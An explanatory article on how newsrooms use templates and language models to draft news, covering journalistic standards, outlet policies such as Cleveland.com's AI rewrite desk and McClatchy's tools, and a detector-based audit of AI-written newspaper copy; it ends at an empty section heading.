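# Drafting News Articles with Language Models, and the Standards for Generated Political Copy

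## News drafting by software and the standards news has to meet

News drafting by software means having a computer program write the running text of a news article. Newsrooms have done this in two ways. The older way uses a *template*, a set of prewritten sentences with blanks that a program fills from a table of figures. News agencies relied on templates for company results and sport well before chatbots arrived. The newer way uses a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in answer to instructions. Most readers will know language models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

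Templates only work when the facts are already in a table. A language model can start from an interview transcript, a press release or rough notes, so it can draft kinds of stories that templates never covered, including political ones. Some newsrooms use language models this way and others forbid it. Drafting is only one use of AI in reporting. A reporter who uses software to transcribe an interview, translate a document or proofread a finished article is still writing the article herself.

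### The stages of an article

An ordinary news story, such as one about a town council voting to close a library, starts when somebody finds it by reading the council's agenda or taking a phone call. A reporter then sits through the meeting, gets the budget papers, and rings the librarian and the councillor who proposed the closure. The notes, recordings, documents and data she brings back are the *source material*. She selects eight or ten facts from the three-hour meeting, decides which goes first, and writes the story. An editor questions and cuts the draft, and the outlet publishes it and corrects any facts that turn out to be wrong.

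Drafting software takes over the writing of a news story and, depending on the instructions, may also take over selecting what goes in it. A person still has to find the story, attend the meeting and make the calls. If a reporter gives a model the full transcript and asks for 400 words, the model has to leave out nearly everything, and she may never notice what it dropped. She can make the selection herself by listing eight facts in order and asking the model to turn them into sentences.

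People still do the editing, but a doubtful sentence is harder to check when a model wrote it. An editor can ask a reporter where a sentence came from, but a model's answer to the same question is more generated text, which someone also has to check against the notes.

### Templates: the Associated Press's earnings stories

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency whose stories other outlets reprint. Its business reporters used to write up about 300 earnings announcements from listed U.S. companies each quarter. In 2014, AP handed the routine part of this work to software. Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* described how the system would work. Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, maintains the figures as companies release them. Software from Automated Insights reads those figures and produces a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. AP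 and Automated Insights designed the structure of the stories together, and each story carries a label disclosing the automation.

Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, reprints a November 2016 earnings story about the snack maker Inventure Foods. The story reports that the company lost 13 cents a share in a quarter when analysts expected a profit of 3 cents, that revenue was $66.5 million against a forecast of $74.7 million, and that the results missed Wall Street's expectations. To produce this, a program needs a sentence with blanks, something like "[Company] on [day] reported a [profit/loss] of [amount] in its [third] quarter". It also needs a rule that picks a ready-made sentence with "missed" if earnings per share are below the average forecast, or one with "beat" if they are above it.

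The people who chose those words chose them for thousands of stories at once. Elizabeth Blankespoor, an accounting researcher who studied the system, told Simmons that the algorithm encodes human decisions about which information to use, how to interpret it and how to word it. She thought it important that journalists had helped build it.

By late 2015 AP was publishing more than 4,000 earnings stories a quarter, up from about 400, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), though AP's own figure for the handwritten stories was nearer 300. Of the companies AP then covered, 57 percent had received no AP coverage before AP automated the stories.

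Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used this expansion to determine how press coverage itself affects trading in a company's shares, a question that had long frustrated business scholars. An article and the event behind it normally arrive together, so traders may be reacting to either. The automated stories came out a few hours after the company's press release and contained nothing that was not already public, which let the researchers separate the effect of the coverage from that of the news. AP had also extended coverage because software made it cheap, not because these companies had become more newsworthy. Since the agency added companies in phases, the researchers could compare those that had begun to get stories with those that had not.

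The published version of the study, summarised in Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, covers 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million, from early 2012 to late 2015. After a company began to get automated stories, abnormal trading volume (trading above the usual level) around its earnings announcements rose by 11 percent on average. An earlier version with 2,433 companies had the same figure. Market depth, the number of shares that can be traded at a given price, also rose. The researchers found no effect on how quickly prices came to reflect the news, which makes sense because professional investors had the numbers within seconds of their release. They attributed the extra trading to small private investors, although they could not see who was reading the stories.

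So a plain write-up of figures that were already public, with no new reporting, was useful to some people. This is probably the best evidence for automating stories that nobody would otherwise write. However, the study measured effects on trading, not whether the stories were accurate, and AP collaborated with the researchers. DeHaan told Simmons it was crucial to the good result that AP's data came "from a reliable, human-vetted source".

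White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* reports an interview with Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge of the rollout, some months after it began. Testing had turned up a fair number of errors, which AP and its two suppliers then fixed. After that, Patterson said, about the only remaining cause of error was a number that someone had entered wrongly at the start, and the automated stories had far fewer errors than the handwritten ones. She gave no counts. She also estimated that automation had freed about a fifth of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, a modest saving compared with the tenfold rise in stories. AP had planned from the outset for its reporters to keep covering earnings, but to write about what the numbers meant.

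### How a language model produces text

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. It generates text using patterns learned in training instead of filling in blanks in prewritten sentences. During training, the program goes through an enormous quantity of text. At each point it predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its numbers slightly to make the actual token more probable. After many repetitions, the numbers encode a good deal of grammar, style and factual information, all mixed together. Further training on sample answers and ratings of answers gets the program to follow instructions.

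When a reporter pastes in her notes and asks for 300 words, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. If *x* stands for the instructions and notes, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the tokens of the article, then the probability of the whole article is

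P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Because of the random draw, the same notes can produce a different article on a second run. More importantly, the notes only shift the probabilities in this formula. A template program copies the revenue figure from a particular table cell, but a language model has no separate copying step unless a developer adds one.

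A language model drafts by predicting likely next words, which usually does no harm. If the notes put Inventure's revenue at $66.5 million and the draft has reached "posted revenue of $", the notes make "66" overwhelmingly likely. If the reporter forgot to include the revenue, a good model will probably never begin that sentence, because developers train models to leave such gaps alone or point them out. If it does begin the sentence, it has to supply a number, which may be merely plausible or may be a real figure from an older article in the training text.

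### How each method goes wrong

A *claim* is a single statement in an article that someone can check on its own. Inventure's loss of $2.6 million is one claim, and the average forecast is another. In a template story, every claim comes from a cell in the table or a rule the designers wrote, so a wrong cell makes the story wrong, sometimes in more than one place. If someone had typed Inventure's revenue as $665 million, the program would have printed the false figure and also reported that the company had beaten the forecast. The program could not have reported that the chief executive had resigned, because its templates had no sentence for that.

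A language model will pass on a wrong number from the notes just as readily. It can also add an *invented claim* (researchers usually say "hallucination") with no support in the source material or in fact. A draft about the library might state that the building opened in 1962 when the notes give no date and the true year is 1974. The false sentence will be as fluent as the ones around it and can appear anywhere in the article.

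This changes what a newsroom can expect from *human review*, a check of the draft by a person before publication. The term means little without specifying what the person checked and against what, because reading a draft for sense is different from comparing each figure with the company's release. AP began by checking every automated earnings story and planned to move to spot checks once the problems were ironed out. Spot checks are reasonable for a template because its errors repeat, so an editor who finds a faulty rule in one story can fix it for all of them. Spot checks of a model's drafts give a useful estimate of how often errors occur, but finding none in one batch does not show that the next article is correct.

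### The standards

Journalists worked out their standards long before this software existed. The best-known American statement of them is the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), first adopted in 1926. Members approved a revision in October 2026, the first in 12 years, with 93 percent in favour, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision keeps the code's four principles: seek truth and report it, minimise harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. SPJ does not investigate complaints or punish anyone, so the code binds reporters only as far as they or their employers choose.

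*Accuracy* means that an article's claims are true and do not mislead. In a 2025 survey described in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, accurate reporting was the duty that Americans most often said their news providers definitely had. *Verification* is the work of establishing accuracy before publication. SPJ's *Code* (2024), in the wording used before the 2026 revision, says that journalists are responsible for the accuracy of their work and should check information before they publish it, going back to the original source where they can. The distinction is useful for generated drafts. If a model adds the library's opening year and happens to get it right, the sentence is accurate, but nobody has verified it.

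*Attribution* means naming where information came from, so that readers can judge the source's reliability and motives. AP's template included attribution by crediting the forecasts to Zacks. A generated draft can lose it by changing "The mayor said costs had doubled" to "costs have doubled", which presents a politician's assertion as the newspaper's own.

On *independence*, SPJ asks journalists to avoid conflicts of interest, refuse gifts and resist pressure from advertisers. It also asks them to identify content provided by outside sources, whether paid or not. This last duty applies directly to drafting from press releases, because a model can turn a company's announcement into something that reads like reporting even though every fact in it came from the company.

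The *separation of news from opinion* works through labels. The old code told journalists to label advocacy and commentary; the revised one, according to The Media Integrity Project's *False Equivalence* (2026), asks them to label opinion journalism and news analysis. A single adjective can cross this line. If the draft calls the closure "long overdue", it has taken a side in what readers will take for a news report. (The revision also tells journalists to avoid false equivalence, a matter of special weight in political stories.)

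*Accountability* covers what happens around and after publication. Journalists should answer questions about their work, acknowledge mistakes, and correct them promptly and prominently. The revised code also requires them to give the people they write about a fair chance to respond to allegations, with no exceptions. A drafting program cannot meet that duty by writing well. A model could produce the stock phrase "did not respond to a request for comment" even if nobody had made the request.

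The SPJ committee wrote its draft revision with software in mind but left out the term "AI" so that the text would not become dated. The draft holds journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". In The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), Chris Roberts, the committee's vice chairman, explained this line by saying he did not want anyone using a technology as an excuse for failing to work ethically and transparently. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) notes that the draft does not forbid using AI to write articles. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University, who advised the committee, told CJR that some journalists might be comfortable having an article written from material they had gathered themselves, as long as they took responsibility for the result.

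The *Guardian*, a British newspaper, instead addresses AI by name in its editorial code, which runs to more than 30 pages, much longer than SPJ's, and also covers older matters such as the right of reply. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* quotes a passage that lists bias, ownership, plagiarism and intellectual property as problems with generated material. The passage then gives the most important objection for journalism, that generative AI "tends to introduce errors and inaccuracies in unpredictable ways". The unpredictability is the main problem. Models have improved a great deal since the *Guardian* wrote that sentence and now make fewer errors, but an editor still cannot tell in advance which sentence will contain one.

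## What newsrooms allow and how much generated copy they publish

Until March 2026, the *Guardian* dealt with that unpredictability by barring staff from using generative AI to make text or images for direct publication, except in specific and unusual circumstances. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* that *Guardian* journalists may now use generative AI for limited tasks such as suggesting alt text (the description of a picture that a screen reader speaks aloud), analysing parliamentary documents and transcribing audio. A person has to oversee the work, and a senior editor has to give explicit permission. Of those three tasks, only the alt text puts a model's words in front of readers.

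In TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Zach Seward, the *New York Times*' editorial director of AI initiatives, called the published article a "red line" for AI use and "sacrosanct". Staff may ask a model for headline ideas that will do well in search engines, but the paper's eight-person AI team mostly builds tools for reading. One of them, Cheat Sheet, goes through large sets of documents, photos or transcripts and puts what it finds in a spreadsheet. Seward said that such research raises none of the ethical questions that writing does. That is slightly overstated, since a bad summary can mislead a reporter, though the reporter can check it against the original document.

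*Current Affairs*, an American magazine of politics and culture, announced in *Why We're Banning AI* that it would remain "handmade", and wrote the ban into its union contract. Werdmuller (2026), in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*, points out that the magazine's journalists may still use AI in their work, as long as they do not write or illustrate their pieces with it. In practice that is close to the *Times*'s position.

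The BBC publishes some text written by a model. A tool called At a Glance summarizes existing articles in bullet points. Another, Style Assist, rewrites regional stories in the BBC's house style, a job that can take a journalist half an hour. A journalist reviews and approves every AI-assisted story, and a label at the top is headed "How we used AI". Both tools work from finished articles, so the reviewer can check the model's version against the original, which is much easier than checking it against notes.

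Reuters, a news agency with many customers in financial markets, has a tool called Fact Genie that processes company press releases. The agency can now publish some breaking financial alerts within six to eight seconds. It requires journalists to verify every claim in its AI tools' output before publication. Six seconds is enough to check one figure against a press release, but probably not much more. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think Reuters can accept the risk because traders notice a wrong number at once, whereas an error in political or investigative reporting may go unnoticed for months or years.

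They also argue that each outlet's use of AI follows from how it earns its money: Reuters sells speed, the BBC depends on public money and a reputation for impartiality, and the *Guardian* depends on a trust and readers' contributions. The explanation fits their three cases, but that is a small sample, and commercial outlets in America do not consistently fit it. The *Times*, for example, is also a business, but its rule is stricter than the BBC's.

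Business Insider went much further than the *Times*. Around the turn of 2026 it ran a month-long pilot of stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", with human editors overseeing them. The subjects ranged from the latest Powerball jackpot to politics briefs and obituaries of chief executives. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told TheWrap that these were quick stories to which more reporting would not necessarily "add a ton of value". That is harder to accept for a politics brief, where somebody has to decide which side's account comes first, than for a lottery number. A few months earlier the site had taken down two freelance essays that appeared to be AI-written, saying it could not verify their author's identity.

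In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) looked for public AI policies at 200 newspapers, chosen because each had published an article that an AI detector flagged. They found no policy at 186 of them. Twelve allowed AI under stated conditions, and two prohibited it. These two were the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, a student paper whose editors may fire a staff member for using AI to produce content. Since both had published flagged articles, either someone broke the rule or the detector was wrong.

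### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, run the best-documented system in which a model drafts news from a reporter's notes. Editor Chris Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman, who had started by mid-January. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes how the desk operates.

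A reporter attends meetings, makes calls and visits people as usual, then passes her notes to the desk instead of writing them up. Newman gives the notes to an in-house version of ChatGPT supplied by the parent company, Advance Local, and the model writes an article. Newman then checks it, and so does the reporter, whose check matters because only she heard the interviews.

The desk also takes material that no reporter has worked on, such as a press release or a meeting transcript that someone forwards. A reporter who did the reporting gets the only byline, and nothing on the story mentions a model. If she did little more than forward a document, she shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn defends the lack of a label by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody discloses using. The comparison is weak because language models, unlike Excel, sometimes make up figures.

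Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that the model sometimes makes up claims and is most likely to get quotations wrong. A model generates quotations instead of copying them, and a single changed word makes a quotation wrong, even where a paraphrase could still be accurate.

Atassi said that no such error had reached publication. The desk was then about six weeks old, and her count would not include any error that both checkers missed.

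She also said that reporters produce as many stories per week as before and have gained a day for reporting in the field. Her example is Hannah Drown, who spent the time at residents' kitchen tables while covering a land deal in rural Lorain County, where the state has been assembling farmland for industry. Drown told CJR that the stories are not exactly as she would have written them, but that the arrangement works as long as she supplies correct notes. An earlier experiment with software that searched websites for leads, gave editing feedback and helped with first drafts had backfired, because the software found so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

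Quinn praised the desk in a letter to readers that also faulted journalism schools for not preparing students to embrace AI. HuffPost editor Phil Lewis wrote that an editor who wanted to take writing out of reporters' work should resign. The American Press Institute was milder. It applauded Quinn's openness but thought his case against the schools relied on anecdote, and complained that he had not explained how AI made the journalism better. Quinn's best answer to that complaint is the extra day in the field, though so far the evidence for it is what he and Atassi report. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, took a middle view. She said a model can write simple stories adequately, and does better if a person reviews them before publication.

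### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers, uses a language model after a reporter has written the story. Its Content Scaling Agent, introduced in 2026, mostly summarises staff articles, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. The *Sacramento Bee*'s newsroom learned of the tool when an editor asked a reporter to review a generated summary of the reporter's own article. Reporters at unionised papers demanded that the company keep their names off the generated versions, and many papers now credit an editor and add a note about AI.

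In principle this is a safer design than Cleveland.com's, because the model starts from an article that a newsroom has already edited. But the tool depends on staff articles, and McClatchy has been cutting the people who write them. In September 2026 the chain laid off at least 90 unionised journalists and media workers. The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters, and the *Miami Herald* lost its city hall reporter. Some papers lost as much as 30 percent of their staff, as Patton reported in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (2026). The layoffs don't prove that the software replaced anyone, but McClatchy did tell the Idaho union that they were not due to an inability to pay wages.

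Two months later, McClatchy executives told staff that the local journalism the company was built on was no longer a viable business. They planned to rebuild around AI, with new lifestyle websites that carry generated articles and sponsored content, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) lists four of the sites: Crime Hunter, Saltwater South, Camp & Country and Student Section. The executives reported that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 percent in a year and unique visitors by 39 percent.

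Some of McClatchy's earlier experiments did not last. In 2025 the *Miami Herald* hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee generated material. By July 2026, a colleague said, that person was covering real estate instead.

### How many articles a detector flags

Policies and announcements do not show how much generated copy reaches readers. The largest attempt to measure it is the audit by Russell and colleagues. They started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that loaded and had a working feed of new articles. About twice a week, from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, 186,507 in all. They then ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, meaning a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. (Some of the audit's authors work for the company that makes it.)

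Pangram splits an article into segments, scores each one, and labels the whole article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. A mixed label means some segments look clearly human and others clearly generated. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, for a total of 17,059 articles, or 9.1 percent.

Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 had 1.7 percent of their articles flagged for AI use, against 9.3 percent at smaller papers. Most small papers publish little flagged copy, but a minority publish a great deal, and at least one publishes nothing else. When the researchers counted each newspaper once, regardless of how many articles it published, the smaller papers averaged 8.5 percent with a median of 2.9, and the 24 large papers averaged 5.0 percent with a median of 1.8. The researchers had circulation figures for only about half of the papers,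 mostly from 2019.

Much of the variation in flagged articles follows ownership. Pangram flagged more than 15 percent of articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two companies that own local papers, but less than 1 percent at Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the *Washington Post*. The companies also differ in where they use AI. Pangram flagged 81 percent of the weather reports at Advance Publications, the group that includes Cleveland.com, and Advance discloses that it uses AI for weather. At Boone, it flagged articles on many subjects, including two-thirds of science and technology articles and more than half of lifestyle articles. At CherryRoad, the flagged articles were concentrated in sport.

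Among topics, weather had the highest average score across all papers, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 and health at 11.7. Scores were much lower for war and conflict (4.3 percent), crime (5.2) and religion (5.3). These averages appear to match what an editor would hope for, with software doing the routine jobs and people handling the sensitive ones, but most of the flagged articles were not about weather. Weather reports made up less than 1 percent of the sample, so even if Pangram had flagged every one, they would account for only about a twelfth of all flagged articles.

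**Language.** Pangram flagged 8.0 percent of articles in English and 31.0 percent of those in other languages, most of them Spanish. To test whether the detector mistakes machine translation for generated writing, the researchers used a language model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. Scores fell by 13 percent on average, so translation was more likely to hide generated text than to make human text look generated. They tried only one translation model, so some doubt remains.

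Only about 4 percent of the writers in the sample had a flagged article. One publication, the *Argonaut*, appeared to be entirely generated. Pangram labelled all of its articles AI-generated, and the researchers could find no trace of the reporters named on them. The researchers also checked 100 articles with each label by hand and found invented claims in 41 of those labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written.

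### Opinion pages

At the big national papers the flagged copy is mostly on the opinion pages. Russell and colleagues compared opinion pieces with other articles at three papers over the same summer:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | Other articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

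They also ran the detector on 44,803 opinion pieces published in the three papers since August 2022. The flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. Guest writers account for most of this. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists were below half a percent. More than half of the pieces concerned politics and government, and the flagged share of those rose about ninefold in a year. Generated political writing in a national newspaper is therefore most likely to appear in guest opinion pieces.

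In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* told opinion writers that they could use AI without disclosing it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (2026). The investor Stanley Druckenmiller had just acknowledged using a chatbot for an article in the paper, and said that he now writes everything with AI. Nieman Lab then asked 24 American newspapers about AI use in opinion pieces. None of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written piece, according to Abu-Fadel's *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (2026).

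A rule against generated submissions is hard to enforce when the writer denies breaking it. On 25 November 2026 the *Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers ran it through Pangram, which attributed more than 70 percent of the text to AI. Alpert told Harrison Dupré, for *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (2026), that he had not used AI, knew that the paper forbids contributors to use it, and had revised the essay several times with its editors. The published text cannot show whether the detector or Alpert is wrong.

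### What a flagged share can show

A detector is on firmer ground with thousands of articles than with one, because its error rates can go into the calculation. Suppose that *p* is the true share of articles with generated text, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human articles it flags by mistake. The flagged share *F* is then

*F* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which gives *p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

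Few of the flags are likely to be false alarms. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot to write with. At that rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flags would be mistakes. The researchers also collected the past work of ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. Pangram flagged almost nothing they had written before ChatGPT but 40 percent of their 2025 articles, so their personal style is unlikely to have triggered the flags.

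Missed AI text is a bigger worry than false alarms, so the audit's figure of 9.1 percent is more likely to be too low than too high. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of Pangram caught 97 percent of fully generated documents. If the version in the audit did as well, the true share is slightly above 9 percent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a harder test, with 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. Pangram labeled 55 percent of them "highly likely AI." If it caught the same proportion in the audit, the true share would be about 16 percent. This second estimate is shaky, because nobody confirmed that a model had written each of the 105 articles and because the audit also counted weaker labels.

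The labels cover generated text of any kind, not only drafts, and they don't show who generated the text or why. A reporter who had a model polish two paragraphs of a story may get the same mixed label as one who had a model write half of it. A small paper that prints a company's generated announcement unchanged may get an AI-generated label even if nobody in its newsroom used a model. The audit found a milder case in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a local paper in California. Pangram labelled an article there human-written, but one quotation in it looked generated, and the person quoted had probably supplied it in that form.

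The same limit applies to the *Times*'s 1.80 percent in the table, the highest share for news among the three papers. That figure may not conflict with Seward's red line, because about 86 percent of the flagged news articles at the three papers were mixed, a result that editing software or a long quoted statement might produce. The audit's 5.2 percent is a better starting point than 9.1 percent for estimating the share of articles that models drafted outright.

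### Since the summer of 2025

The audit's data is more than a year old, and the Cleveland.com desk, Business Insider's pilot and McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent all began after the audit ended. Desai and colleagues provide a newer figure that resembles an update, but it comes from a test of whether language models could match Pangram on fresh text. They used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram had labelled 188 AI and 812 human.

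The 19 percent share of generated articles in this sample does not establish that the share in the press has doubled, because the sample was built to test detectors. People who build such tests often select articles to make sure they have enough generated ones. Unless Desai and colleagues chose theirs without regard to the label, the figure of 188 reflects the design of the test and not the press as a whole. The set also combines opinion with news, and the audit found a sixfold difference between the two in the share of generated articles at the national papers. The set has no mixed articles, although this version of Pangram has a mixed label, so the researchers must have left them out or sorted them into the other two groups. Either choice changes the proportion.

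The other recent figure comes from a technical analysis, cited by Mills Rodrigo, of two McClatchy papers, the *Miami Herald* and the *Kansas City Star*. It found generated content in up to 20 percent of the articles on their sites. That figure is a maximum, and McClatchy attracted scrutiny because it was using AI heavily, so it doesn't represent American newspapers in general. The national share has probably risen since the audit, because many newsrooms have since started drafting with models, but nobody has repeated the count on a comparable sample.

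## Deciding whether a model should draft a given story

Most newsroom rules on AI give little help to an editor assigning a particular story. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), drew on studies of 97 such policies. Most of them tell staff to supervise the tools and verify the output, but few explain how, and some refer to "appropriate" uses without defining the word. Tomás Dodds, who teaches journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a similar complaint to Shreiner in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* Newsrooms promise to keep a person in the loop, he said, "But when and how much oversight do you have?" The Mexican outlet La Silla Rota has built a chatbot that answers its journalists' questions about when to use AI. Writing such answers requires first taking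 a view on the general arguments.

### What drafting can add

Chris Quinn of Cleveland.com argues for using AI because his newsroom has shrunk from some 400 people in the late 1990s to 71 now. In *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026), he says, "If AI can do part of our job, then why not let it," and suggests leaving people the part it can't do.

The newsroom says the rewrite desk frees a day a week for each reporter, but the value of that day depends on how the newsroom uses it. Leila Atassi has said that output has not risen. That is hard to reconcile with what Quinn told Oremus and Nover, that reporters covering Cleveland's outlying counties are now expected to file four stories a day. Even with one day kept free, that is sixteen stories a week, and few reporters were writing that many by hand. The two accounts are consistent only if Atassi was describing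 the newsroom as a whole, or if the desk is also raising output, which Quinn has said is not its purpose.

Covering neglected places is a better reason to have a model draft a story than saving reporters time, because the alternative may be no story. The desk mostly produces short, straightforward pieces from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties, where the paper closed most of its bureaus more than a decade ago. The AP's earnings stories had already shown that people use plain write-ups of things nobody used to cover.

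However, much of the gain in coverage comes from using software to find stories that a person then writes. Hannah Drown, the Lorain County reporter, learned of overcrowding at a high school from a tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings. She wrote the story herself, and it led to a longer feature. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s Scribe tool summarises public meetings across dozens of municipalities and school districts and ranks what happened by newsworthiness, according to OpenAI, whose technology it uses. Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI* describes how The Beacon, a nonprofit newsroom in Kansas City, tested models on meeting transcripts from the Kansas and Missouri statehouses to find story ideas. An editor could use all of these tools and still forbid drafting. Drafting with a model also helps when a story, such as a vote to resurface a road, is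 worth twenty minutes of somebody's time but not an hour.

Speed is the easiest benefit to observe. The Norwegian tabloid *Dagbladet* has what its AI manager called a "quotation story machine". A reporter enters a story from another outlet, such as the *Daily Mail*, and gets a draft in seconds. In *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026), the manager said that reporters had written three such stories in an evening alongside more important work, and that these were often the most-read pieces of the day. However, a rewritten *Daily Mail* story contains no new reporting and repeats any errors in the original.

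The case for using a model is stronger for translation, since the model starts from a finished text and somebody can compare the two. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, must publish some content in Nynorsk, the country's less-used written standard, and one of its journalists had a model translate his own copy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists* (2025), reporters described using models to translate English material into Bangla. CNTI's reviewers warn that a translation tool can make every doctor a man and every nurse a woman, which a person who doesn't know both languages well is unlikely to spot. A newsroom should therefore publish a translation only after a bilingual colleague has read it.

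### What drafting can cost

Werdmuller quotes two reasons from *Current Affairs*, the magazine that wrote its ban into a union contract. Its editors want technology that workers use to help themselves, rather than technology that replaces them. They also don't want readers "being fed things that look like people's genuine thoughts" but come from "disembodied mathematical formulas".

Quinn could accept the first reason, since he too says that he does not mean to replace anyone. The real disagreement is over the second. It is persuasive for a magazine of political essays, whose readers pay for particular people's opinions, but much less so for a rain forecast. Most news falls in between, because even a report without opinions reflects somebody's judgement about what matters. Drown says that she still outlines the story, decides what the news is and sets the tone. If she does, the judgement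 in the article is largely hers even if a model writes the sentences, but not if she just forwards a transcript and asks for 400 words.

Writing also shows reporters what they don't know. Convergence Magazine's *Generative AI Policies* rule out generated text because writing gives authors a chance to clarify their positions, strengthen their arguments and consider other views. The magazine publishes political strategy, but the same reasoning applies to reporting. A reporter writing up the library closure gets to the sentence about savings and realises that she never asked whether the figure includes redundancy pay. A model given the same notes can produce a fluent story that hides the omission.

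A reporter who has a model draft a story may miss questions she would have noticed while writing it herself. This may have happened at Cleveland.com in September 2026, when the AI desk published a short story about a county official's resignation. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026) complained that the story read like a copied press release, and that a reporter who hears "personal reasons" ought to ask what the reasons are. People rewrote press releases without asking questions long before they had software to do it. A reporter can also guard against the danger by outlining the story first, or by asking the model to list what her notes leave unanswered. The danger doesn't arise with a football score, because there is nothing to discover.

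The worry about skill is harder to test. Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed nine managers and journalists at four Norwegian news organisations, some of them both before and after the September 2025 parliamentary election. Much of what they learned concerns the quizzes that match voters with parties, which Norwegians completed millions of times. The broadcaster TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern with AI tools because its experienced political journalists were busy. She said four or five errors got through because she had not checked properly. She also kept a question in which the tool had used "working capital", a phrase people use to argue against the wealth tax, but an economics journalist noticed it before publication.

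The researchers draw their catch-22 from cases like this. Newsrooms rely on experienced people to catch a model's mistakes, but if models do the work, fewer people will get that experience. A study of nine people over ten months cannot show that anybody's ability declined, and the researchers present the decline as a risk. The study does show, worryingly, that a manager who believes the tool is good will give the job to somebody who knows less.

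Quinn suggested to CJR that recent graduates take the rewriting role so that they learn what makes a good story. Editing other people's copy has taught many journalists to write, but a graduate at a rewrite desk never sees the parts of a meeting that the reporter left out of her notes. One *Plain Dealer* staffer told Oremus and Nover that the tools deprive younger journalists of training, and one applicant for a reporting fellowship withdrew after learning that it involved no writing.

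The decision also depends on how much the story relies on its prose. McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent rewrote a feature about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar, and the result was "choppy and charmless", according to a *Northwest Labor Press* account that Phillips quotes in *What We're Reading*. This is one anecdote from a labour newspaper, and human reporters can also write uniform prose, since news agencies have spent a century training them out of an individual voice. Uniform prose does little harm to a list of road closures, but it ruins a feature like the dog story, which people read for its charm.

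Finally, cheap copy may crowd out reporting. McClatchy's cuts are the obvious example, but better-run papers have the same incentive. Quinn said that stories generated from his reporters' podcasts drew more than 10 million page views last year. In an interview quoted in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026), NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss argues that AI is unpopular and that publishers should "focus on humans that are telling stories and holding power to account". Quinn would reply that software pays for such people, and that papers without it are closing. This dispute can't be settled over a single story because it depends on the budget. An editor who wants the saved hours to go into reporting needs to schedule them for it.

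### What newsrooms have measured

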